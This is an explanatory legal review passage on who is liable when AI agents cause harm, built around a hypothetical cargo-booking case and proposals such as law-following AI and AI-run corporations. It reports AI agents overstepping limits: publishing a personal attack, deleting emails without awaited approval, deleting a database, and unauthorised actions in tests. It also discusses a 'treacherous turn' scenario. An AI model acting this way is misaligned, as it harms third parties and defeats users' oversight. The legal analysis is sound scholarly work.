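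| A coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code was rejected | An authorised goal that moved towards drift | The developer or deployer, if nobody had to review posts; the operator too, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave it |

Three of these cases rest on news reports, a blog post or allegations, and no court has yet applied the standard. The Davos case is closest to the importer's. The user said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

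Under Yao's standard, the €65,000 order and the cancellation both needed confirmation. A short chain connects the cancellation to the importer's goal, since cancelling a booking frees space and lets the parts ship sooner. The importer would therefore probably not be liable for the cancellation, and the likely defendants would be the Singapore firm and the Irish company. If the Singapore firm had kept no log of the cancellation, the court could draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing record would have hurt the firm's case. The court could also make the firm disprove fault. This would help a stranger who cannot see either company's internal workings. The standard would not determine whether the supplier can enforce the order, but it could help the importer recover the price from the Irish company.

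The main objection is that the agent asks its own side for confirmation, and a manager who urgently needs parts might approve a step that harms somebody else. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to approving requests, that the likely defendants keep the logs, and that the standard cannot make a judgment-proof company pay. Most of the examples involve one agent and one user. When an Irish company's agent engages a Singapore firm's agent for a Dutch importer, it is unclear which of the three should receive the request.

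*Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the comparison between an AI agent's deviation and an employee's frolic. Courts often ask whether the employee was pursuing a personal purpose, and software normally has none, so the paper would hold the provider responsible for every deviation. This rule is simpler than Yao's test, and a victim could use it without a complete log.

### Design as evidence of fault

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended, foresaw or failed to prevent, and an AI agent can make these hard to establish. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, want courts to examine the system for evidence about the people behind it, without giving the software itself any rights or duties. Courts would treat what the developer built the system to maximise as evidence of the developer's purpose, the risks the system predicted as evidence of what the developer should have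 foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care the developer took.

In their main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. In this hypothetical case, the developer's documents show that it rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance and that its testers had reported the copying. The system's log contains a warning of probable infringement, followed by a decision to proceed. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, which was easy to evade.

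Mukherjee and Chang draw a graph that connects the user, the developer and both kinds of bot, and weight each connection as heavy, moderate or light. The developer's connection to CreatorBot is heavy. The user's is light if they only asked for a report, but heavy if they told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

They judge the safeguards by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A seller would therefore be careless to leave out the human check from the earlier example, which costs €15,000 and saves €16,000 on average.

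In a graph of the importer's case, the heaviest connection would probably run from the Singapore firm to its sub-agent, especially if the sub-agent's log identified the booking as another customer's. The importer's connection would be light because the importer set spending limits and never mentioned cargo. The Irish company's connection would fall between the two because the company let the purchasing agent engage outside agents.

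This method could punish developers for building systems that record risks. A log showing that the sub-agent had information about whose booking it was cancelling would be strong evidence against the Singapore firm, so the firm might prefer software that records nothing. Yao's adverse inference would remove much of the advantage of keeping no records, so the two proposals would work better together.

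Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing about any risk reflected in their training data. That seems too broad, since a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known kind of harm. But they would find no fault if the behaviour was truly unforeseeable, so the victim would bear the loss. That defence may become harder for developers to use. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases.

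It is also unclear how much courts need a new framework. Mukherjee and Chang apply theirs to lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. A court allowed the claims to proceed under ordinary antitrust law, and 27 defendants agreed to settlements totalling $141.8 million. This supports the view that a system's design is useful evidence, but also suggests that courts can already use such evidence. The framework also leaves causation and damages to existing law, so the stranger would still have to overcome the restrictions on claims for purely financial loss.

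### Loyalty duties for suppliers

An AI agent can also fail its user by favouring the company that supplies it. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products, profits and advertisers against the alternatives. Disclosure would help only a little, because a customer may never see the options the agent rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore make developers and deployers fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. A fiduciary would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would similarly ban conduct that benefits the agent service at its user's expense.

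The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) found no supplier that expressly accepted duties of loyalty in the consumer terms it surveyed. A law imposing these duties would probably have to prevent suppliers from excluding them by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that legislatures already do this for some human agents. California, for instance, requires talent agents to hold a licence and bars them from splitting fees with employers.

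Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, derives four duties from the reliance that companies invite when people use their assistants for months:

- *Loyalty* means not putting the company's interests above the user's.
- *Care* includes looking for harm that users cannot detect themselves.
- *Good faith* limits the purposes for which the company may change the assistant.
- *Candour* requires the company to announce important changes in advance.

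A conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody is harmed, just as a trustee may not invest trust money in a venture from which she profits, however well it does. Lange would require a company to eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, the company would have to neutralise it, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement targets from those who decide how the assistant treats users. If neither is possible, it would have to stop the conflicted activity.

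On the known facts, disloyalty did not cause either of the importer's losses. The sub-agent cancelled the stranger's booking to get the importer's parts delivered sooner, and an agent trained only to be loyal might do the same. Riedl and Desai would therefore train agents to be loyal except when an act breaks the law. Loyalty would matter more if the Singapore firm had paid the Irish company a commission for each job its agent passed on. The importer might then claim the commission without proving that it had lost money.

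Lange's duties of care and candour would be more useful to the importer, although the theory is mainly about personal assistants. The Irish company would have to check whether its agents were exceeding their limits across all its customers, and give notice before the model changed. Lange acknowledges that this monitoring has a drawback, because the company would have to observe its users more closely.

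The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have criticised similar proposals for online platforms. In Lange's summary, they object that the conflict of interest is part of the business model, that the duties are hard to enforce at scale, and that calling a company a fiduciary may displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the theory to long-term assistants and proposing independent reviewers with access to training data. The narrower scope is sensible, but the reviewers would achieve little unless a law required companies to give them that access.

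European proposals give the user more direct control. The European Law Institute adopted model rules in April 2025 that require the supplier of a digital assistant to let consumers confirm or object to the assistant's contracts, though consumers can opt out of that control (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*). The rules also address suppliers' conflicts of interest and limit when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's. They do not protect the importer, because it is a business.

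### Duties and decisions that people cannot hand over

In private law, a person with a *non-delegable duty* can hire someone else to perform it but is still liable if the person hired is careless. In *Woodland v. Essex* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractors' negligence because it had taken charge of a vulnerable child and handed over part of its own duty to look after her.

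The stranger would probably also fail the similar test used by Singapore's courts, having had no earlier relationship with the importer, the Irish company or the Singapore firm. A legislature could require anyone whose AI agent can change bookings to prevent interference with other people's bookings. Because software can't be careless in law, the statute would have to compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful human clerk. The Singapore firm would then be liable even if it had chosen and tested its software well. The main objection is that this comes close to strict liability and would give small operators another debt they might be unable to pay.

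Public law can restrict delegation of the decision itself. If a statute gives a power to a particular official, courts generally presume that the official may not pass it to an outsider without permission. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak clearly if it wants the agency to decide major questions.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies these ideas to governments and companies that use AI to help govern AI. Legislatures often delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims. People who delegate to advanced AI face the same two problems. Caputo suggests delegating for limited purposes and reserving some decisions, such as setting critical risk thresholds, for humans or for AI systems under close human direction. For example, an AI system could research and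 propose a threshold for when a company must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person could accept or reject it.

Caputo also wants AI systems to give reasons and consider public comments. A judge who can't assess an agency's science can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than inventing a justification later. This is harder to check with a model, because its written explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Caputo hopes research into models' internal workings will eventually make their reasons easier to verify than those of human officials.

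No comparable rule stops a private company from letting software buy its components. But a court or legislature could borrow the principle that important powers must be granted in clear words. A general instruction to buy parts would then never authorize interference with a stranger's contract. That rule would confirm that the sub-agent lacked authority, but the booking would be safe only if the carrier enforced it too. The objection to a longer list of forbidden decisions is that it would soon block useful work, such as an assistant cancelling a family member's dental appointment.

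### What went wrong in Robodebt

Blycha and colleagues cite the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme as documenting widespread harm from automated decisions made without adequate legal control. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. It took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Robodebt averaged people's income across fortnights. A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would average A$1,000 every fortnight and so appear to have hidden income while claiming. Officials had previously made more of their own enquiries, such as asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some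 433,000 people before conceding in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

Australian law already treated a computer's welfare decision as the decision of the head of the department, so every debt had a responsible official, even if nobody had considered whether the student owed the money. Having an employee approve each debt would not have been enough if the employee had to apply the same averaging rule. A requirement to give reasons would have been more useful, because nobody could have pointed to evidence of what the student earned in a particular fortnight.

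### When human approval is real control

Lawmakers who worry about AI agents often want a human to approve important steps. Approval can prevent harm, but it can also merely shift blame to the user. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can make users approve actions an agent has already taken, so that a harmful outcome looks like the user's own decision.

Suppose the importer's manager had received a message in month 14 offering faster shipping and asking whether to proceed, and the sub-agent had cancelled the stranger's booking after she agreed. Her approval should not make her company responsible for the cancellation, because she could not have known that anyone would lose a place on the ship. If the message had said that the agent would cancel another company's booking to make room, she would deserve much of the blame. The lawyers in *Mata* also had real control. They could have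 looked up the cases, checking them was part of their job, and they kept defending them after others questioned whether the cases existed.

The approver also needs enough time to review each request and the power to refuse it. If a manager approves 300 requests in 50 minutes, she has spent an average of ten seconds on each, and a court should treat her approvals as weak evidence of control. If she had to approve only steps that are hard to reverse or affect outsiders, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest, she would have time to read the requests.

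European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on individuals. Giving a human a formal role may not be enough to avoid this restriction. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself be a fully automated decision of this kind if a lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan.

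Approval requirements also have to be enforced by technical controls, because an agent may not follow an instruction to wait. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a Meta AI security researcher who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but the agent deleted emails anyway. It would have been safer if the email system had blocked deletions until she approved them.

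Some users will prefer to turn off approvals. Yao would let that choice increase the user's share of the blame, but only if the user understood the specific risk. An importer that turned off approvals for orders under €20,000 would have accepted the risk of a bad €15,000 order, but not the risk of a cancelled booking, which it had no right to approve.

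## Whether AI agents should have legal duties or personhood

Rules on design, loyalty and approval all place duties on people and companies. Some lawyers would also place duties on the AI agent itself, or give it assets that a court could seize. The law has always allowed an entity to have some of a person's legal rights and duties without having all of them, so the objection that software is not a person does not rule out either proposal.

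### What the law can grant separately

People in this debate often conflate four questions about legal and moral status. An entity *owes duties* if a court can find that it broke the law. It *has rights* if others owe it something, such as payment under a contract. It *owns assets* if it can hold money or property in its own name. It is a *moral subject* if how people treat it matters for its own sake, perhaps because it can suffer.

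| Entity | Owes duties? | Has rights? | Owns assets? | Moral subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baby | Almost none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship, in American maritime law | A court can hold it liable | No | No, it is the asset | No |
| "Law-following" AI agent | Yes | No | No | Left open |
| "Algorithmic corporation" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, and left open for the AI agents that run it |

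The law can give an entity some rights or duties without giving it others. A company can own a factory and sue its customers, though no one thinks it has feelings. A baby can inherit a house but is not liable for breaking a vase. A ship can be liable without owning anything. In *The China* (1868), a steamship leaving New York hit another vessel while under the direction of a pilot whom state law had required the owner to take. The US Supreme Court held the ship itself liable, so the injured party could recover from the ship's value.

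Duties without rights are rarer. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, give slavery as the historical example and reject it as a model. They also wonder whether a society that relied on AI agents could keep denying them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a less troubling precedent in Spain, where some entities without legal personality, such as an estate that no heir has yet accepted, can owe tax. The comparison is limited because the heirs ultimately bear that tax, and an AI agent has no heirs.

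### An agent that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an agent can serve its principal faithfully and still break the law. They call such an agent an *AI henchman*. If its principal would have to pay for any wrong that came to light, the henchman avoids the wrongs that people are likely to detect and trace, and commits the others. A *law-following AI* agent is also loyal, but it refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

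Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about statutes and judgments. They would start with the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They prefer law to ethics as the standard because elected legislatures make laws, people broadly agree on where to find them, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

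An AI agent can break a rule only if the rule applies to it. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make AI agents *legal actors*. The law would impose duties on agents and treat their acts as their own, without giving them rights or personhood.

In the stranger's claim over the cancelled cargo booking, vicarious liability fails because software cannot commit a tort. If Singapore made the sub-agent a legal actor, a court could find that the sub-agent committed a tort by cancelling the booking. A further rule could then make the Singapore firm liable for that tort, as an employer is for an employee's.

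Many wrongs also require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention may consist largely of a plan to bring something about and a disposition to act on it. A court would then have to decide only whether the sub-agent cancelled the booking to free the space, not what it felt. If it did cancel for that reason, the stranger might be able to use the rules on deliberate harm, under which courts compensate purely financial losses more readily. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest the simpler route of extending negligence liability to such losses when an AI agent causes them by acting unlawfully.

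Critics reply that duties belong to the person using a tool, which is how the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that people should blame a stabbing on the attacker and not the knife, but they think that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its own blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. The example seems to better support a duty on the knife's maker, since a knife cannot pay a fine and somebody has to build the retracting blade. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept this, because they would also require developers and principals to ensure their agents follow the law. The agent's own duty then serves mainly as a standard for judging what those people built.

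The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest for governments, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them public power. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how much to require of private companies in advance. One modest option is to make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Another is to let people cancel disadvantageous contracts that an AI henchman, an agent willing to break the law for its principal, induced them to sign.

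A law-following sub-agent would probably have refused to cancel the booking, since Singapore makes it an offence to alter computer data without authority. It might still have placed the €65,000 order, because exceeding a spending limit is not usually a crime. The refusal also depends on effective training. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the database despite having explicit safety rules.

### Which country's law?

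O'Keefe and colleagues list ten questions for further research, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should interpret them, but not which country's law applies. Their most developed suggestion is that an agent predict how a court would decide. The agent would have to ignore improper influences, so it could not count an act as legal because it expected to bribe the judge. But it would also need to know which court's decision to predict, and the importer's case could reach courts in five countries.

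The simplest rule would be for an agent to follow the law of its deployer's country, because a regulator could test it against one legal system before release. But deployers would then have a reason to move to a country with lenient laws. A rule based on where an act takes effect would fit how European courts choose the law for most torts, but the agent would need to know the place in advance. The sub-agent could have worked out that a cancelled Singapore sailing would cause harm in Singapore, but it would have had more trouble locating the harm from an act affecting a shared database with users in 30 countries.

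An agent that instead had to obey every country with a connection to the act could face conflicting laws. If the importer's agent found cheap parts in Cuba, the US embargo might forbid the US developer to assist with the purchase, while an EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with that embargo. No choice would satisfy both, so the agent would have to stop and ask a person. The rule would also make agents enforce repressive laws, such as a duty to report a customer's political opinions.

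A narrower approach starts with rules that all the countries share. All five countries in the importer's case have laws against tampering with other people's data, so the agent could refuse the cancellation without first choosing which country's law to follow. Shared rules cover serious wrongs reasonably well but leave out local rules on matters such as licences, consumer rights and tax. For those, the deployer could specify the governing law and have the agent refer conflicts to a lawyer.

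Tests of legal ability do not remove the difficulty, because a high score on American law is weak evidence that an agent understands Vietnamese law. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report on a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that many such tests depend on the jurisdiction.

The workshop participants also discussed the danger of agents obeying the law too strictly. People tolerate many laws partly because nobody enforces them every time, and software that applied every traffic or privacy rule literally could make those laws much harsher than legislators intended. Somebody would also have to decide whether agents should follow a statute's exact words or its purpose, and whoever decided would have great power, since a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. In *Law-Following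 AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues would give AI agents more than duties. Their *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI agents run. If the Singapore firm used one for its sub-agent, it would work as follows:

1. The firm registers the corporation and discloses the human owners. A later change of owner takes effect only once the register records it.
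2. The corporation receives a unique number and some assets. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The owners give an AI manager a secret digital key that controls the corporation.
4. The manager issues limited tokens to other AI agents. One agent might be able to read shipping schedules, and another to spend up to $100.
5. Every act carries a digital certificate, which the other side checks against the public register. Without a certificate, the corporation has legally done nothing.
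6. If a certified act causes harm, the victim can sue the corporation and collect from its assets.

The certificate would settle many arguments about authority. An A-corp could not escape responsibility by showing that an employee acted outside their job, as an ordinary company sometimes can, because the law would recognise no separate actor inside it. An A-corp could also be an agent in law, since it is a legal person. If the importer authorised an A-corp to buy components, ordinary agency law could bind the importer to its orders. If the A-corp exceeded its authority, the supplier could claim compensation from it.

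The owners would normally have *limited liability*, so they could lose what they had put into the corporation but not their other property. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use such corporations. They rely on existing exceptions to limited liability for owners who order a wrong, carelessly build a dangerous system or abuse the corporate form. In cases of abuse, courts can "pierce the veil" and make the owners pay personally. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that these exceptions are too weak.

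### Why scarce resources might make agents careful

A-corps are also meant to solve the problem of thick identity, or telling AI agents apart by their goals. The argument has five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals and change course when costs change.
2. Almost every goal requires resources, and an agent without computing power cannot run at all.
3. An A-corp is the main way for AI agents to hold and spend resources.
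4. An agent with a broad token can spend the corporation's assets on its own goals, and the manager has no legal remedy if it does.
5. Courts take assets from a corporation that causes harm.

If these are true, a manager will give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest. For example, a manager trying to book a flight to Istanbul might want help from a copy of itself that was told to book one to Copenhagen. It could let the copy research taxis, then book one, and trust it with more only if that went well. A manager that trusts the wrong agents will lose the corporation's money, and the corporation will stop running. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to behave like single agents with stable goals and a good reason to avoid lawsuits, so nobody would have to work out how many AI systems were inside each one.

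The first two premises are plausible. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation is some evidence that penalties affect how models behave, but it is not evidence that a corporation made up of models would develop stable goals over several years.

The third premise holds only if unregistered agents struggle to buy what they need. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use of A-corps would not achieve this. A stranger never chooses which AI agent to deal with, and some businesses would rather not know who is behind a profitable customer. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant acts and businesses to check the certificates, perhaps making those that fail to check jointly liable. Under such a rule, a carrier that accepted a cancellation from an uncertified agent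 might itself owe the stranger compensation.

Competition also rewards profit even when it comes from harming others, so an A-corp that cancelled strangers' bookings and seldom got caught could outlast an honest rival. The corporation's assets ultimately belong to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that owners might withdraw the money and close the corporation if its AI manager spent money on its own goals. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI agents use some assets as they like, as a kind of salary. Without such an arrangement, it is unclear how much an AI manager would lose if a court seized the corporation's money.

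### Human motives, betrayal and wealth

Fines deter people because people fear losing money. Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine could also deter an AI agent that fears nothing, if losing money makes the agent's task harder. This is a fair reply to the charge that they treat software as if it had human motives, but their prediction still depends on the agent's goals staying reasonably stable.

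A more serious worry is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI agent behaves well until it is powerful enough to defect. An A-corp might help it gather the resources to do so. Arbel and colleagues reply that those resources would at least be visible, so a court could confiscate them. They add that a lawful way to become rich would make lawbreaking less attractive, and that other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to resist one that turned on everybody. They do not claim that this solves the whole problem. The threat of confiscation would do little to deter an agent that expected courts to have no power over it after it defected.

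If A-corps succeed, they could also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the gains from AI may go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and pay the money to people who had lost their jobs, and voters could keep AI agents out of critical sectors. But the wealth of an A-corp is also the wealth of its human owners, so A-corps would spread the gains more widely only if more people owned them or governments taxed them. Rich owners would have a strong incentive to lobby against such taxes.

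### Agents with no owner

Every A-corp starts with a human owner, but an AI agent might lose its owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms somebody. They suggest treating the agent somewhat like a ship whose owner can't be reached, so that a court could seize its operating money or "arrest" its software.

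Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that communities confer personhood for practical reasons, and that nobody can discover whether an AI agent really is a person. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can separate. Property already works this way, since somebody may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise be subject to penalties without having a vote. It would always need an "address", a stable identity through which people could find it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations.

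A legal person's bundle of rights and duties can also consist mainly of protections. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that comes to feel a duty to care for an AI system trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, after consulting it for decades. They also warn that companies can exploit such feelings by designing AI companions that seem like persons.

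This approach is useful for the ownerless agent, because a court can decide what to do with its money without settling whether it is conscious. It is less satisfying on moral questions, because if an AI system could suffer, its suffering would matter even if every government found it convenient to ignore. The test of usefulness also doesn't specify who should benefit. Limited liability, for example, is much more useful to a company that deploys AI agents than to a stranger whose cargo they displace.

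### The case against a new legal person

Every A-corp must have identifiable human owners, so opponents can argue that the victim already has someone to sue when the system works as planned. The owners chose to run the agent, gave it money and access, and hoped to profit from it. Arbel and colleagues object that liability does not deter people from harm they could not practicably have prevented. But strict liability would give owners a reason to limit what their agents can do and would compensate the victim.

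Personhood could also protect firms at the expense of people their agents harm. At present, everything the Singapore firm owns could be used to pay a judgment against it. If it moved the sub-agent into an A-corp, a victim who could not prove a separate wrong by the firm could claim only against the A-corp's assets. Asking a court to pierce the corporate veil and hold the firm liable may not help. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly ran ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone did not make him personally liable.

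AI agents might make such arrangements cheaper. Chaffer and colleagues liken agents that discard their identities to shell companies that are recreated at machine speed. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp would cost money, and that large companies do not create millions of subsidiaries to serve their customers. This is reassuring only if the law requires substantial minimum funding. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime and to settle wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues think governments could counter this by controlling access to large markets and computing power.

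Even a perfectly rational AI manager that responded to incentives exactly as Arbel and colleagues hope might not be careful enough. The Irish company, with €100,000, would not buy the €15,000 check on cancellations. An A-corp with €50,000 would have even less reason to buy it, and its manager would decline, because the check would save the company only €2,000 on average.

This objection applies much less to law-following AI, under which the agent has no assets and its principals remain liable. A different objection to that proposal is that the agent's duty may be unnecessary, since a legislature could instead require companies to build agents that do not do what would be illegal for a human.

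### The stranger against an A-corp

Suppose the Singapore firm had run its sub-agent through an A-corp that held €50,000, and a court found the A-corp liable for the stranger's whole loss.

| Who is liable | Most the stranger can collect | Loss left with the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp with €50,000 | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| A-corp with €50,000 and compulsory insurance of €500,000 | €400,000 | None |
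| Singapore firm, with no A-corp but the same compulsory insurance | €400,000 | None |

In the first version, the stranger recovers an eighth of the loss, and less if anyone else has a claim. If the Vietnamese supplier also won a €65,000 claim against the A-corp and the two shared its assets in proportion to their claims, the stranger would receive about €43,000. To get more, the stranger would have to pierce the corporate veil or prove that the firm itself had been careless.

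Insurance of €500,000 changes the result if the policy covers purely financial losses and has no exclusion for AI. It could also make the €15,000 check worth buying, if the insurer can see that the check is in place and lowers the premium. The workshop participants had doubts about relying on insurers to encourage such precautions, because insurers do not seem to have improved security much in cyber insurance, a similar field. If the sub-agent cancelled two such bookings in a year and the policy paid no more than €500,000 in total, the A-corp could pay only €550,000 of the €800,000 loss.

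The last row of the table shows the difficulty for supporters of A-corps. A legislature could require the Singapore firm to insure its AI agents directly, as many countries require car owners to insure their cars, and the firm's other assets would still be available to pay claims if the policy ran out. The A-corp's main legal advantage for the stranger is that it could commit a tort itself, so the court would not need to find a careless engineer. The law could achieve the same thing without capping what the firm has to pay if it made the sub-agent a legal actor and the firm liable for the sub-agent's torts.
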